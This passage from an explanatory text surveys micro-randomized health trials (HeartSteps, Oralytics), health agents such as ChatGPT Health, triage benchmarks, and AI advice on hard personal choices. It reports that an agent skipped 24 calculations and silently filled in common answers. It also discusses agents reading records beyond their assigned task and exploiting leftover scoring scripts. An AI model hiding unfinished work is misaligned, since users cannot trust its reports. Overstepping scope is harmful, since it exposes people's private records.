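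For these reasons designers set a minimum and a maximum for the chance of a prompt, such as 20% and 80%. If prompts raise the woman's chance of brushing from 50% to 70%, then with one prompt in five left out, she brushes about one time fewer every 25 evenings. The program leaves out those prompts partly so that it can adapt to her later, and partly for research that will benefit other people.

### HeartSteps

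A *micro-randomized trial* randomizes each decision instead of assigning each person to one treatment for the whole study. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Russell and colleagues, 2020) explains the method using the HeartSteps trial, which lasted 42 days and gave each participant up to 210 decision points. Whenever a participant was available, the app sent an activity suggestion with a fixed probability of 60%. The app did not learn during the trial, which was meant to collect evidence that a later program could learn from.

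Nobody can observe how many steps a person would take in the same half hour both with and without a suggestion. But because the trial assigns suggestions at random, the average difference in steps between prompted and unprompted half hours estimates the average effect of a suggestion among people who were available. This is the effect of one more suggestion on top of those a person has already had. It can't show whether six weeks with the app are better than six weeks without it, because everyone in the trial had the app.

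On average, a suggestion increased steps in the next half hour by about 14%. The result fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06), and Qian's team published it in a draft that had not been peer reviewed. On the first day a suggestion increased steps by about 66%, but the effect shrank daily. Judging by these two figures, it would have reached zero after about four weeks if it shrank at a steady rate. People may have grown used to the suggestions or tired of them. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, a later reanalysis, left out ten of the 37 participants because they had never interacted with the app.

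HeartSteps suggested either a walk of two to five minutes or a brief movement, such as standing up and rolling the arms. According to *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data* (2024), the walking suggestions increased steps significantly and the movement suggestions did not. Step counts are a fair test of only the walking suggestions, since a person can follow a movement suggestion without taking a step.

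### Rewards that stand in for health

More steps in the next half hour do not necessarily mean better health. Someone who takes a walk when the phone suggests it may skip the one she would have taken later. The 2024 reanalysis found a larger effect on steps over 40 minutes than over 30 or 60. The effect may be smaller at 60 minutes because some people only took a walk earlier than they would have, or because the same extra steps are a smaller share of the total over a longer period. According to its protocol, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the successor trial, HeartSteps II, lasts a year for each participant. That is long enough to show whether the effect of a prompt lasts, but all participants again have the app, so the trial can't compare their health with that of people without it.

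The gap between reward and goal is wider in MiWaves, a program meant to help people aged 18 to 25 use less cannabis. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes its 30-day trial with 122 participants. The program took account of recent cannabis use when deciding whether to prompt, but its reward was based on engagement with the app and its messages. Engagement is easy to measure twice a day, and people can't benefit from messages they never read. But the program would get a higher reward from someone who reads every message and uses as much cannabis as before than from someone who cuts down and then loses interest in the app.

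### Oralytics

Unlike HeartSteps, Oralytics learned during its trial. Between September 2023 and July 2024, 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles each used it for 70 days, with 140 decision points per person. Every Sunday the algorithm revised its estimates using new data from all participants. It decided whether to send a prompt based on the time of day, the person's recent brushing, the number of recent prompts and whether they had opened the app the day before.

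*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined what the algorithm had learned from the 72 participants with usable data. It found prompts effective in the evening for people who had recently averaged about 28 seconds of good brushing, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It found them ineffective in the morning for people who had averaged about 100 seconds, received more prompts and opened the app the day before.

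To see whether these patterns could be due to chance, the team simulated the trial 500 times with prompts that had no effect in the situation being tested. Both patterns stood out clearly from the simulations, but an apparent benefit for poor brushers in the morning did not, so it was probably due to chance. The team tested 16 situations, which makes it more likely that at least one would stand out by chance.

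Their paper does not report how much a prompt improved brushing on average or how that effect changed over the ten weeks. The researchers left this for the trial's main analysis, which they do not appear to have published yet. The evidence that the algorithm learned something is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improved participants' dental health.

Many of the prompts also came too late. Participants gave their usual brushing times at the start, and the program scheduled prompts by those times throughout. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,808 mornings and evenings on which a participant both received a prompt and brushed. In 47.6% of them, the participant brushed before the prompt arrived. The algorithm could choose whether to send a prompt but not when, so it may have wrongly learned that prompts don't work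 for some people whose prompts were only late.

In a new randomized trial, the program learns the timing of prompts. It predicts when the person will brush and sends the prompt before then, leaving a larger margin when it is less certain. For example, if it predicts 8:00, it might prompt at 7:30 when its uncertainty is 30 minutes and at 6:30 when its uncertainty is 90 minutes. The program now decides at random, with equal odds, whether to send a prompt at all.

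Gullapalli's team has early results for the first 20 people to finish. On the mornings and evenings when they brushed, they did so within three hours after the program's chosen time in 59% of cases, compared with 49% for the times they had originally given. The gain was not statistically significant with a two-hour window. The comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, because prompts went out at its chosen times and could have led people to brush soon afterwards. The results also don't yet cover how well people brushed. In data from the earlier trial, the method did worse than the stated times for a participant with a very irregular routine.

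### One policy for everyone

The 2023–24 version of Oralytics learned a single policy from everyone's data, an approach called *full pooling*. One person supplies only 140 results in ten weeks, and brushing varies a lot from day to day for reasons unrelated to prompts. If each person had a separate model, its decisions would be guesses for much of the trial.

A policy that suits the average person may suit some individuals badly. Suppose prompts add 20 seconds of brushing for three people out of four and reduce it by 20 seconds for the fourth. The average effect is a gain of 10 seconds, so a pooled program would keep prompting all four. It could stop prompting the fourth person only if its data, such as how recently she opened the app, distinguished her from the others.

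After the trial, Trella's team compared the two approaches in simulations built from the participants' data. Average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 with a separate model for each person. There was no clear difference among weaker brushers, at the 25th percentile. These results support pooling as a reasonable choice for a short trial, but a gain of 0.3 seconds is small compared with the risk of serving some people badly for much longer. The new timing model combines the two approaches by starting everyone with estimates from the earlier trial and then adjusting them with each person's own data.

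### Newer trials and messages written by language models

Recent trials have extended the method to loneliness and family life. In *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms*, Elmer, Wolf and colleagues (2025) tested a program that prompted people to contact friends or family. The 25 participants were waiting for psychotherapy, and their answers to short surveys triggered the prompts. Over 18 days they received 377 prompts and completed 2,689 surveys, about seven per prompt, so most of the burden came from answering surveys. A trial of that size can show that people will tolerate such a program, but it can hardly show that the program relieves depression.

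*A pilot effectiveness study of a just-in-time micro-randomized controlled trial* describes a program that sent parents seven texts a day for two weeks to get them and their young children moving. The texts interrupt the parent partly for the child's benefit, so a reward based only on the child's activity would leave out the burden on the parent.

Language models can now write the messages. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), a bandit algorithm chooses the type of message and a language model words it to fit the user's circumstances. Users rated messages about the benefits of activity higher than messages about the harm of inactivity, so the type mattered even with personalized wording. But people may like a message without walking more. Better wording also may not prevent fatigue. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), which studies activity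 messages that a language model writes to convey a personality, cites evidence that fatigue builds up over many messages, so researchers could miss it if they only compare responses from one message to the next.

### Agreeing to a policy that will change

Someone who agrees to use a program that learns gives standing consent to decisions under a policy that doesn't exist yet. Nobody can tell her how often it will prompt her in the sixth week, but the operator can describe how it will learn. Trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health must register their interventions in advance, including any algorithm. Trella's team designed Oralytics to run with as few manual changes as possible. Its policy changed every Sunday, but the team set the reward, the two possible actions and the method of updating before the trial began.

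A person can consent to a range of possible actions if she knows how wide it is, much as people can join a drug trial without knowing which treatment they will get. Oralytics could only choose whether to send a prompt, at most twice a day, and the worst likely result for a participant was annoyance. An update that moves most of her prompts to the evening would stay within such an agreement. The operator should ask her again before having the program message her partner as well, or changing its reward from brushing to time spent in the app.

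The Oralytics trial admitted only people willing to consent to passive collection of data on their brushing at home for ten weeks. A person consenting to a learning program should also know that it will sometimes withhold a prompt that would probably help her, in order to compare outcomes with and without prompts. If the program pools all users' data, she should know that other people's behavior will change the prompts she gets and that hers will change theirs. If she leaves, the program can stop messaging her at once, but what it learned from her data may continue to affect other people unless the operator removes that data and recalculates the policy.

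### When the software fails

Trella, Ghosh and colleagues also report that the Oralytics and MiWaves teams ranked possible faults by severity. The most serious, such as sending far too many prompts, would harm participants' experience or ruin the data. Less serious faults would stop the algorithm from learning or deciding properly, and the lowest level covered events that staff only needed to document. Automatic emails alerted staff to problems, and staff also checked a dashboard or their inbox every day.

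The teams wrote *fallback* rules for the faults they could foresee. Each morning Oralytics prepared a schedule of prompts for the rest of a participant's 70 days, so that the phone could follow the latest schedule if the server went down. If the system couldn't build a schedule, it decided whether to send each prompt by coin toss. If new data were missing or garbled, the algorithm stored them but didn't learn from them.

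Phones in the Oralytics trial had to use their stored schedules twice, when the algorithm went down for two days in November 2023, affecting 23 participants, and for two days in January 2024, affecting 24. The coin toss keeps the trial's data usable but can change how many prompts a participant gets. Oralytics sent prompts on only about a third of occasions overall, so someone it had learned to prompt rarely would get more prompts during a fault than before it.

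Developers had no rule prepared for some other failures. Early in the Oralytics trial, the central server didn't wait long enough to collect everyone's schedule and sent some participants blank ones. Staff noticed that few people had prompts scheduled and fixed the error the next business day. On the first day of the MiWaves trial, researchers removed some fraudulent participants, but the algorithm's records still listed them. As a result, one participant received the decision meant for another, and the developers took up to a day to correct the error.

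Neither team ever detected an unreasonable number of prompts or a probability outside the limits. But the teams checked the number of prompts and not their content, which would matter more if a language model wrote the prompts. They also checked for technical faults but not for a poor policy. A program that works as designed can still send someone useless reminders for ten weeks, and staff would probably find out only if she complained or they reviewed her results individually.

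## Assistants connected to a person's health records

Insulin pumps and prompting programs each make one kind of decision from a few kinds of data. An assistant built on a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, accepts any health question a user types. Some assistants can now also read a user's medical records and smartwatch data.

To answer a personal question, the assistant first works out which data it needs and retrieves them. Language models still handle long series of numbers poorly, so some systems have the model write a short program to do the calculation. The assistant then searches medical sources for information such as the normal range for a blood test and combines it with the user's data. Finally, it answers, asks for more information or, if it has the tools, takes an action such as booking an appointment. Developers use the term *agent* for a language model that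 works through several steps with tools.

### Google's Personal Health Agent

*The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Google that divides this work among three specialized AI agents. The team began with 1,370 questions people had asked Google's search engine, chatbot and Fitbit services. Most fell into four groups: general health knowledge, the person's own data, wellness advice, and symptoms.

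A *data science agent* analyzes numbers from wearables and medical records. A *domain expert agent* interprets them using medical knowledge, and a *health coach agent* helps the user set goals and identify obstacles. All three run on Google's Gemini 2.0 models. A central program, the *orchestrator*, reads the user's question, gives each agent its part of the work, merges the results, and reviews the draft answer before the user sees it.

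In one example, a user asks what her biggest sleep problem is and how she can improve. The system reports that deep sleep makes up 12.7% of her night, compared with a recommended 20–25%, and that her average "readiness" score is 48.9, when the ideal is 70 or more. Before it recommends anything, it asks when she goes to bed, whether she has a bedtime routine and whether she wakes up rested.

The data agent works in two stages. For a vague question such as "Am I getting more fit?", it first plans which measures to use, which months to compare and how to handle missing days. It then writes code to carry out the plan and runs it in an isolated environment. If the code crashes, the agent receives the error message and tries again. Code that runs can still be wrong. For example, if it counted every day without the watch as a day with no steps, it would report that a fit person was becoming less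 active. The team therefore scores plans partly on whether the agent checked that it had enough data.

Heydari's team ran ten tests of the separate agents and the whole system, which took about 1,100 hours of human work. Many of the tests used data from a study of 1,165 Fitbit users who had also taken blood tests and filled in questionnaires. For the tests of the whole system, the team chose 50 of these people to represent ten common health profiles. Twenty ordinary users and five health coaches then rated conversations based on their data. The team concludes that each specialist agent had an advantage in its own field. The tests measured the quality of plans, answers and conversations, but didn't follow users to see whether they slept better or became healthier. Google presents the system as research, not a product, and its models are now several generations old.

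### Reading the numbers and interpreting them

Later systems have extended this design. For example, *A Task-Oriented Multi-Agent Framework for Complex Wearable Health Analysis* (2026) describes one that records which tasks each part of a question led to and which earlier results each agent received. This record should make it easier to trace errors passed from one agent to the next.

*HiMe* (2026) presents a health assistant that people can run on their own computers, and tests newer models on wearable data. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.94 out of 1 on single questions about the data. Each model also summarized how a person was doing from the wearable data alone, and another language model compared the summary with the person's own report of fatigue, readiness and stress. On this task Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 14.6%, and the best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 46%.

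Some of that shortfall probably comes from the data, because two people with the same heart rate and hours of sleep can feel different. So better models may not close the gap, and asking the person how tired she feels would often work better.

Medical facts also go out of date, for example when a doctor changes a dose. *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management* (2026) presents a test for assistants that remember a user over time, based on the medical histories of 20 hospital patients. The test contains 4,680 user goals, about 180 of which concern a value that has since been updated. The scoring also covers how an assistant responds to critical readings, and what it stores and discloses about the user.

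*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the work of hospitals and researchers rather than consumers' questions. Six agents had one attempt at each of 75 tasks with real patient data, and each task was graded pass or fail. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 57.3%, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both passed 50.7%, and Claude Opus 5 passed 32%. With so few tasks, the gap between first and second place could be due to chance, but the gain from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is large.

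Opus 5.5 answered all 51 questions about the contents of patient records correctly, but it passed only four of the eight tasks that required finding errors researchers had planted in more than 800,000 rows of data. No agent passed more than three of ten tasks with CT scans or two of ten with MRI scans. For someone who relies on an assistant to read her records, the weak result on planted errors matters most, because she is unlikely to know which entries are wrong.

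Agents can also hide unfinished work. When Liu's team gave Opus 5 all 51 questions at once instead of in five groups, it answered 27 correctly, down from 48. It had skipped 24 of the calculations and filled in the most common answers from its training examples. Someone who saw only the finished list could not have known which answers it had calculated.

### What ChatGPT Health and its rivals can read

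OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 in *Introducing ChatGPT Health*. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health With Apple Health Integration* (2026) describes the first version, a separate section of ChatGPT with a waiting list. Users could connect Apple Health, medical records and apps such as MyFitnessPal, Peloton and the grocery service Instacart. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT Health in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and users could connect medical records only in the United States.

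OpenAI began opening Health in ChatGPT to all adult users in the United States on 23 July 2026 (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health Feature for All US Adults*, medical records come through b.well, a company that gathers data from about 2.2 million American healthcare providers. At launch, the models were GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users.

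ChatGPT can compare lab results, summarize what has changed since an appointment, track medications and look for links between sleep, exercise and health, as MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Apple Health Integration Now Rolling Out to U.S. Users* (2026) reports. These functions are at A0 and A1 on the five-level autonomy scale because the user decides what to do with the answer. OpenAI states that the product is not meant to diagnose or treat. But no clinician sees an answer before the user does, so the user may act on bad advice before anyone can correct it.

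The News International's *Is sharing health data with ChatGPT worth the risk?* reports that Apple's rival assistant, Siri, can handle many health questions on the phone itself in iOS 27. For others, it sends Apple's servers only the data that the question requires. Oura and WHOOP, which make wearable health trackers, have their own digital coaches. HiMe goes further than Apple in keeping data with the user, but users have to set up and maintain the software themselves.

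### Advice on how urgently to seek care

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well the first version of ChatGPT Health handled triage, which means judging how urgently someone needs care. They wrote 60 patient cases, and three physicians set the right advice for each: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. In half the cases, the physicians accepted either of two neighboring levels. The team ran each case in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles such as a lack of insurance, and whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and collected the 960 answers on 9–11 January 2026. The paper's supplement lists the model as a version of GPT-5 mini.

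ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, instead of going to the emergency department, in 33 of 64 answers (52%) about clear emergencies. It also recommended seeing a doctor to 65% of the patients who could safely have stayed at home.

The 52% comes from only two conditions. A worsening asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis for the other five. In some asthma answers, ChatGPT Health recognized an early sign of failing breathing but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The team also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, and ChatGPT Health missed none in 128 answers. Across all six conditions, it missed 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often it fails real users, because that depends on which emergencies they have.

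The test also provides some evidence on whether connecting medical records makes advice safer. Adding lab results and other measurements raised ChatGPT Health's accuracy in the clear cases from 55% to 78%, largely because it sent fewer healthy people to a doctor. It missed 56% of emergencies with the measurements and 47% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. In one case of suicidal thoughts, a banner with a crisis line appeared only when the team left out the patient's normal lab results.

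Reassurance from friends or family also affected the advice. In cases where the physicians had accepted two levels of urgency, ChatGPT Health departed from its usual recommendation in 13% of answers when friends or family had offered reassurance, and in 3% when they had not. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the test was too small to rule out a difference that would matter to patients.

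The researchers' prompt did not let ChatGPT Health ask questions, which a nurse would do first. It had to answer with one of four letters, using only the information in the message. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much this format affected the result by giving the same 60 cases to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original prompt, the models gave advice that was not urgent enough in 17% of answers to the emergency cases. The rate was 50% when the team rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, and 21% when the models had to answer the rewritten cases with a letter.

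In the free answers that counted as errors, the models typically told the patient to get care the same day, and often to go to the emergency department if a home test was abnormal. The two language models that scored the answers had to reduce this advice to a single letter, and chose the one for "within 24 to 48 hours". Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free answers depended on something the patient had not yet checked or reported, and 37% asked the patient a direct question.

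These results make the 52% a poor measure of what ChatGPT Health would do in a conversation, but they don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro's team tested other models because it could not get ChatGPT Health in its region. In every format, most answers to one asthma case recommended less urgent care than the emergency department, although the physician who checked a sample of the answers doubted that this patient needed to go there.

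The two teams also disagree about which way the test is biased. Ramaswamy's team argues that the test was easy, because real patients describe their symptoms less completely and can misapply even correct advice. Fraile Navarro's team replies that real patients can answer follow-up questions. Researchers would need tests with several rounds of questions and answers to settle this, and neither team has run one on these cases.

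Tests of other models give mixed results. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 8% of answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, ten times each. GPT-5 was the only model to miss an emergency, in five of 40 attempts, even though many of the other models were older. However, only two of the 45 cases were emergencies.

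OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 Instant has become better at recognizing symptoms that may need urgent care and at asking follow-up questions, according to IBTimes Australia. The claim is based on the company's own evaluations. Engadget's *OpenAI once again makes the case for giving ChatGPT your health records* reports that a pastor is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice led him not to seek treatment for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung.

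### A sound answer from an incomplete record

An assistant can reason correctly from someone's records and still give dangerous advice. Suppose a 58-year-old woman asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a few days for a sore knee. Her assistant reads the records from her family doctor and her usual hospital, which show healthy kidneys, no history of ulcers and one medicine, a statin for cholesterol. It finds no problem with taking ibuprofen alongside the statin and tells her that a few days at the standard dose should be fine.

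Three weeks earlier, while she was visiting her sister in another state, doctors at a hospital there treated her for a blood clot and prescribed a blood thinner. She never connected that hospital's records to the assistant. Taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner can cause serious bleeding.

The assistant mistakenly treated a medication list without a blood thinner as proof that she wasn't taking one. Google's data agent should check for missing data, such as the seven empty days that appear when someone doesn't wear the watch for a week. But looking for gaps wouldn't reveal a missing prescription from an unconnected hospital, because the list has no blank entry where it should be.

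The assistant should therefore have asked her about blood thinners before it answered. Suppose 4% of women her age take one, and the connected records list it for three out of four of them. If her list includes none, there is still about a 1% chance that she takes one. If wrongly approving ibuprofen is a thousand times as harmful as asking an extra question, the same ratio as in the fall example, asking is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 0.1%, provided she answers correctly. The assistant could ask, "Do you take a blood thinner, or any other medicine that isn't on this list?"

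Her watch also recorded almost no steps for three days around the time of the clot. If such a gap is ten times as common among people who have just started a blood thinner as among others, the chance that she takes one rises to about 9%, though a cold could also explain the gap.

An assistant should ask about a gap in the records when the missing fact could change its advice and a mistake could do serious harm. Asking about every gap would soon exhaust its users. Engadget reports that ChatGPT can prompt users to review their conditions, medicines and family history. Such a review would help this woman only if she did it after she left the hospital. The assistant could also tell her which medicines it had considered and when her doctor last updated the list, so that she could notice what was missing.

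### Health data in other conversations

People give health data to different parties for different reasons. A woman tells her doctor about her depression to get treatment, wears a watch to train for a race and uses a shopping app to buy food. Each company or clinic knows only part of her life. An assistant connected to all three could infer things she never told anyone. For example, it could infer that she is pregnant from her sleep, heart rate and a change in her groceries.

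In January, OpenAI promised that ChatGPT Health would be a space separate from other chats. Since the July version, ChatGPT can use connected health data in any conversation where they seem relevant. In an example from MacRumors, a user asks for a restaurant and gets suggestions that fit her diet. OpenAI found that more than 70% of health questions came up in everyday conversations, IBTimes Australia reports.

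Few people would object to that, but the same assistant also answers questions about work and relationships. If the woman with depression asks for help with a message to her manager about a missed deadline, a draft that mentions her illness could harm her at work, even if every word is true. She connected her records to understand her treatment, and may not have expected the assistant to use them when writing her emails.

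OpenAI says it does not use connected records, Apple Health data or the conversations that draw on them to train its models or target advertising. Users can make ChatGPT ask for permission each time before it uses their health data. But users, like busy clinicians, may stop reading requests that come too often, so a better default might be to ask once for all conversations in the Health section and each time everywhere else.

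Users can disconnect a source at any time. The News International reports that OpenAI then deletes the data within 30 days, but that details already used in past conversations remain until the user deletes those too. The woman with depression would have to find and delete every mention of it in her old chats. Her records may also include her mother's cancer or her brother's addiction as family history, and neither relative agreed to share that with OpenAI.

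### When an agent goes beyond its task

An agent's *scope* is the set of data and actions that the user or operator has authorized it to use. A login often gives access to more than that. Suppose a man asks an agent to find his latest cholesterol result in his hospital's online portal. His login also opens his therapist's notes and his wife's records, which he can see because he helps with her care. An agent that reads those too has gone beyond what he asked for, even if the portal doesn't block it. His wife's agreement to let him see her records also doesn't cover a software company processing them.

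A technical limit on the agent is safer than an operator's instruction to stay within its task, which the agent may misread or ignore. The portal could give the agent a separate login that opens only this man's lab results, so a poor decision would expose nothing else. The portal could also show him a log of the files the agent opened.

Liu's team took similar precautions in HealthAgentBench. They kept the correct answers and the scoring program out of the agents' reach, turned off web search, and blocked internet access except to the models themselves. They also read records of the agents' work to look for unintended shortcuts. If an agent could succeed by finding a scoring script left behind by mistake, for example, they redesigned the task. An agent in a real hospital portal may find open files it was not meant to see, and nobody will have tested every path through the portal in advance.

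An agent that goes beyond its task does more damage when it can change things as well as read them. Liu and colleagues describe two other benchmarks, MedAgentBench and PhysicianBench, in which agents retrieve information from simulated or test record systems and place medical orders. A patient who finds that an agent has opened the wrong file can revoke its access but can't undo the disclosure. If it has ordered the wrong drug, someone has to notice before she takes it. An operator can let the agent prepare orders and leave a clinician to send them, which keeps the agent at A2.

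## Personal dilemmas put to a general assistant

People also ask ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants whether to leave a partner, change career or move a parent into care. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of users regularly ask language models for personal advice. There is no agreed measure of whether someone was right to leave a partner, whereas an insulin pump can check each dose against the next glucose reading.

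### What facts can settle

Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether her 83-year-old mother should move into a care home. Her mother lives alone and has fallen twice this winter. The daughter lives an hour away and has a job and two children at school.

Much of this question is factual. For example, if the care home costs $6,000 a month and five hours of help a day at home costs $4,500 a month, the mother's $2,000 monthly pension and $120,000 in savings would cover 30 months in the care home or 48 months at home. The assistant can do this calculation and, if it can search the web, look up local fees and inspection reports. It may also find facts that make the decision easier. If the care home has an eight-month waiting list, the mother can put her name down now and decide later. She might also be able to try the home for a month before selling her house, which would be much harder to undo.

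Safety is only partly a factual matter. The assistant can estimate how likely another fall is and how much a night carer would reduce the danger. These estimates cannot determine how much risk is worth taking for the parent to keep living at home, or how much of her working life the daughter should give up to make that possible. A fall detector's designers decide in advance how to weigh such considerations, but the daughter may not have decided this when she consults the assistant.

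If the mother understands the choice, she decides where to live, and her daughter decides how much help to offer.

### Options on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that many choices like this have no best answer. In *Hard Choices*, she describes a hard choice as one where each option is better in some relevant respects, yet neither seems at least as good as the other overall.

In *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, Kozlovski (2023) explains her main argument with the example of someone torn between working as a musician and working as an accountant. Suppose that neither career is better for him overall. If they were equally good, an extra $500 a year for the accountant would make accounting the better choice. For many people in his position, the extra $500 would not settle the choice, so the two careers are not equally good. Chang calls such options *on a par*. They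 can be compared and are similar in overall value, but neither is better and they are not equal.

A system that gives each option a single score cannot represent a choice where neither option is better and slightly improving one doesn't make it better than the other. Either one score is higher, or the scores are equal and the slightest improvement to one option breaks the tie.

Chang distinguishes parity from two better-known explanations of why choices are hard. One is that the values are *incommensurable*, meaning that no unit measures them both. She accepts that many values are incommensurable, but points out that this doesn't always make a choice hard. No unit measures both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement, yet the achievement clearly adds more to a person's well-being.

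The other explanation is that the person doesn't know how the options compare. Chang replies with the example of a diner who has tasted a lemon sorbet and an apple pie. The diner has all the information she needs about which tastes better to her right now, but she may still find neither tastier, even after whipped cream improves the pie.

The diner example shows that something other than ignorance can make a choice hard. Chang's extrapolation from such cases to larger ones is less secure. The daughter doesn't know whether her mother would make friends in the care home or fall again next month, and if she did, one option might turn out to be clearly better. Other philosophers think it is indeterminate which option is better in such cases. Chang objects that people could then settle a hard choice arbitrarily, which would leave nothing hard about it. Few people would toss a coin over their mother's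 future, but they might refuse out of respect for her rather than because the options are on a par.

If the options are on a par, Chang thinks a person can still choose rationally by making a *commitment*. The person puts herself behind one option and so gives herself a new reason for it. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* gives Chang's example of choosing a partner. Someone who commits to Harry makes him the best person for her to spend her life with. She could instead *drift* into a life with him without committing to it. Kozlovski adds that someone who lets an AI system make a hard choice gives up the power to shape who she is. The daughter could commit to keeping her mother at home and arrange her work around that, but she can't make the commitment for her mother.

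In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang welcomes machines' help with such decisions and proposes that they learn to recognize when options are on a par and bring in a human at that point. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026) reports her view that forcing a ranking on such options distorts their value. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) objects that she doesn't specify which kind of AI she means and assumes that machines must identify hard choices as people do. The objection has some force for an assistant that only gives advice, since the person using it can still recognize the hard choice herself, but less if she does whatever the assistant suggests.

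### Learning someone's values, or helping her commit

One reply to Chang is that a system could learn what a particular person values and rank the options for her. Suppose the mother asks the assistant herself. With invented scores out of 10, staying at home gets 8 for independence and 4 for safety, and the care home gets 4 and 9. Staying at home scores higher overall if independence has more than about 56% of the weight. If everything she has said and done suggests a weight of 70–80%, the assistant can tell her that staying at home fits her values better, which she may find useful.

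If the evidence is compatible with any weight from 40% to 70%, the ranking could go either way. A nicer room that raises the care home's independence score to 4.5 only moves the tipping point to about 59%, which is still within that range. A system could use this pattern to flag a possible hard choice. Chang would say it detects uncertainty or vagueness about the weights, which she distinguishes from parity, but it would probably flag many cases of parity too.

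Learning someone's values therefore helps most when she has settled priorities but has lost sight of them. It helps less when the situation is new to her, as frailty is to the mother. Telling her that she will probably choose the care home also doesn't give her a reason to choose it. And advice can change the values that the assistant is trying to learn. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites research on recommender systems that shaped their users' preferences instead of adapting to them. After a year of weekly advice, some of the evidence about the mother's values would reflect what the assistant had told her.

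Another reply is that a system could help her make a commitment. The Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes an app that Chang's team is prototyping with a language model. The user enters a choice, and the app identifies whether it is a hard one, goes through the values at stake and draws out commitments that could resolve it. The user still makes the choice, with more help than a list of pros and cons would give her. But the app has to judge correctly which choices are hard. If it treated staying with a violent partner as on a par with leaving, it would invite her to commit to a dangerous mistake. Its wording could also steer her toward one commitment without her noticing.

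### Whether people follow the advice, and whether it helps

Luettgau's team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, asked a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed a personal problem with their health, work or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Among those who discussed a problem, the team also randomly varied whether the model had personal details about them, whether it gave concrete or general advice, and how much its instructions stressed safety.

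Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The rate was still 62% among people who had rated their problem as very severe, and above 60% for advice that an automated rating classed as high-stakes. Personal details increased the overall rate slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

The advice did not improve well-being more than a chat about hobbies did. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed suggestions about their hobbies. People who are ready to change something may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better later.

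These results do not show that the advice was useless. The control group also talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't compare AI advice with a friend's advice or with none. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people were happier just after talking to a chatbot than after writing about the same topics in a journal. Well-being after three weeks is also a poor test of some decisions, since the daughter may feel miserable for months after her mother moves and still think they chose well.

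Participants self-reported whether they had followed the advice, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The researchers had told participants to treat the advice with caution, and a filter blocked replies that might be harmful. Only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful, so the trial provides little evidence about how people respond to bad advice.

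Studies of longer use don't show a clear benefit either. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people who had emotional conversations with an AI for a month had no better emotional health afterward than people who had talked to one only once. People who discussed politics for a month did slightly better. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the month or the single conversation, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

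Akbulut's team at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model every day for five days. The model was given a summary of earlier conversations for one group, a profile from a survey for another, and no personal information for a third. Repeated use, rather than personalization, accounted for most of the change in how competent, useful and close the model seemed. Asking the model for advice also affected how willing people said they were to ask other people. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a 28-day trial of daily conversations with ChatGPT and concludes that emotional support from AI shifts people's preferences even when they did not choose to receive it.

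### Flattery in a quarrel

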